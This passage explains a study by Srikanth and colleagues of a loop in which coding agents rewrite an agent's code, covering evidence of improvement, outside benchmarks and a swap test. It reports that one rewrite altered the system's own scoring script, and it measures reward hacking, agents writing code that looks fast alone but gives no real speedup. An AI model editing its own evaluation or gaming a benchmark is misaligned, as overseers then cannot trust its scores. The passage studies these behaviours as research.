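Seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence of improvement on their own, since about four of 99 useless rewrites would be accepted by luck under the earlier null calculation, and two further runs accepted only two and four. The timing is better evidence, because five of the seven came after the 27th rewrite, when luck alone would have produced about 1.3. Lucky acceptances should become rarer as the best score rises.

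The best evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the run. The final agent matched or beat the commercial one on all of them, including a weather forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks. But progress wasn't steady, since the version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four.

Many of the accepted changes are easy to understand. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one keeps several strategies going and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts seven to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. Other changes had no effect. For example, a new rule for avoiding lucky scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

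One rewrite also repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The fault was real and the repair seems harmless, but the system changed part of its own evaluation, and some of the rise in the hidden score could have come from that change. This is another reason the outside benchmarks are a useful check.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, using a task in which agents speed up small pieces of code. They counted an agent as cheating if its code was fast when measured alone but gave no speedup in a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although nothing in the loop had rewarded this. The commercial agent's rate was 39%, a difference from the final agent of only about three of the 38 cases, so the fall during the run is more convincing than the lead over the commercial agent. The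 fall does show that behaviour a loop doesn't measure can get better as well as worse.

Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits. But the commercial agent proposed all the changes, so the improver stayed the same. By the earlier definitions, this was an ordinary loop that produced a better agent.

The swap test addressed the recursive claim. Both arms started from the version accepted at step 47. In one, the commercial agent kept proposing changes, and in the other, the step-47 agent rewrote its own code. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.782 with the commercial agent and 0.780 with the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent.

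The researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs per arm are too few given how much the runs varied. The step-47 agent was not obviously worse at the job. A firmer answer would take many more runs, with outside benchmarks at the end of each, which they considered too expensive.
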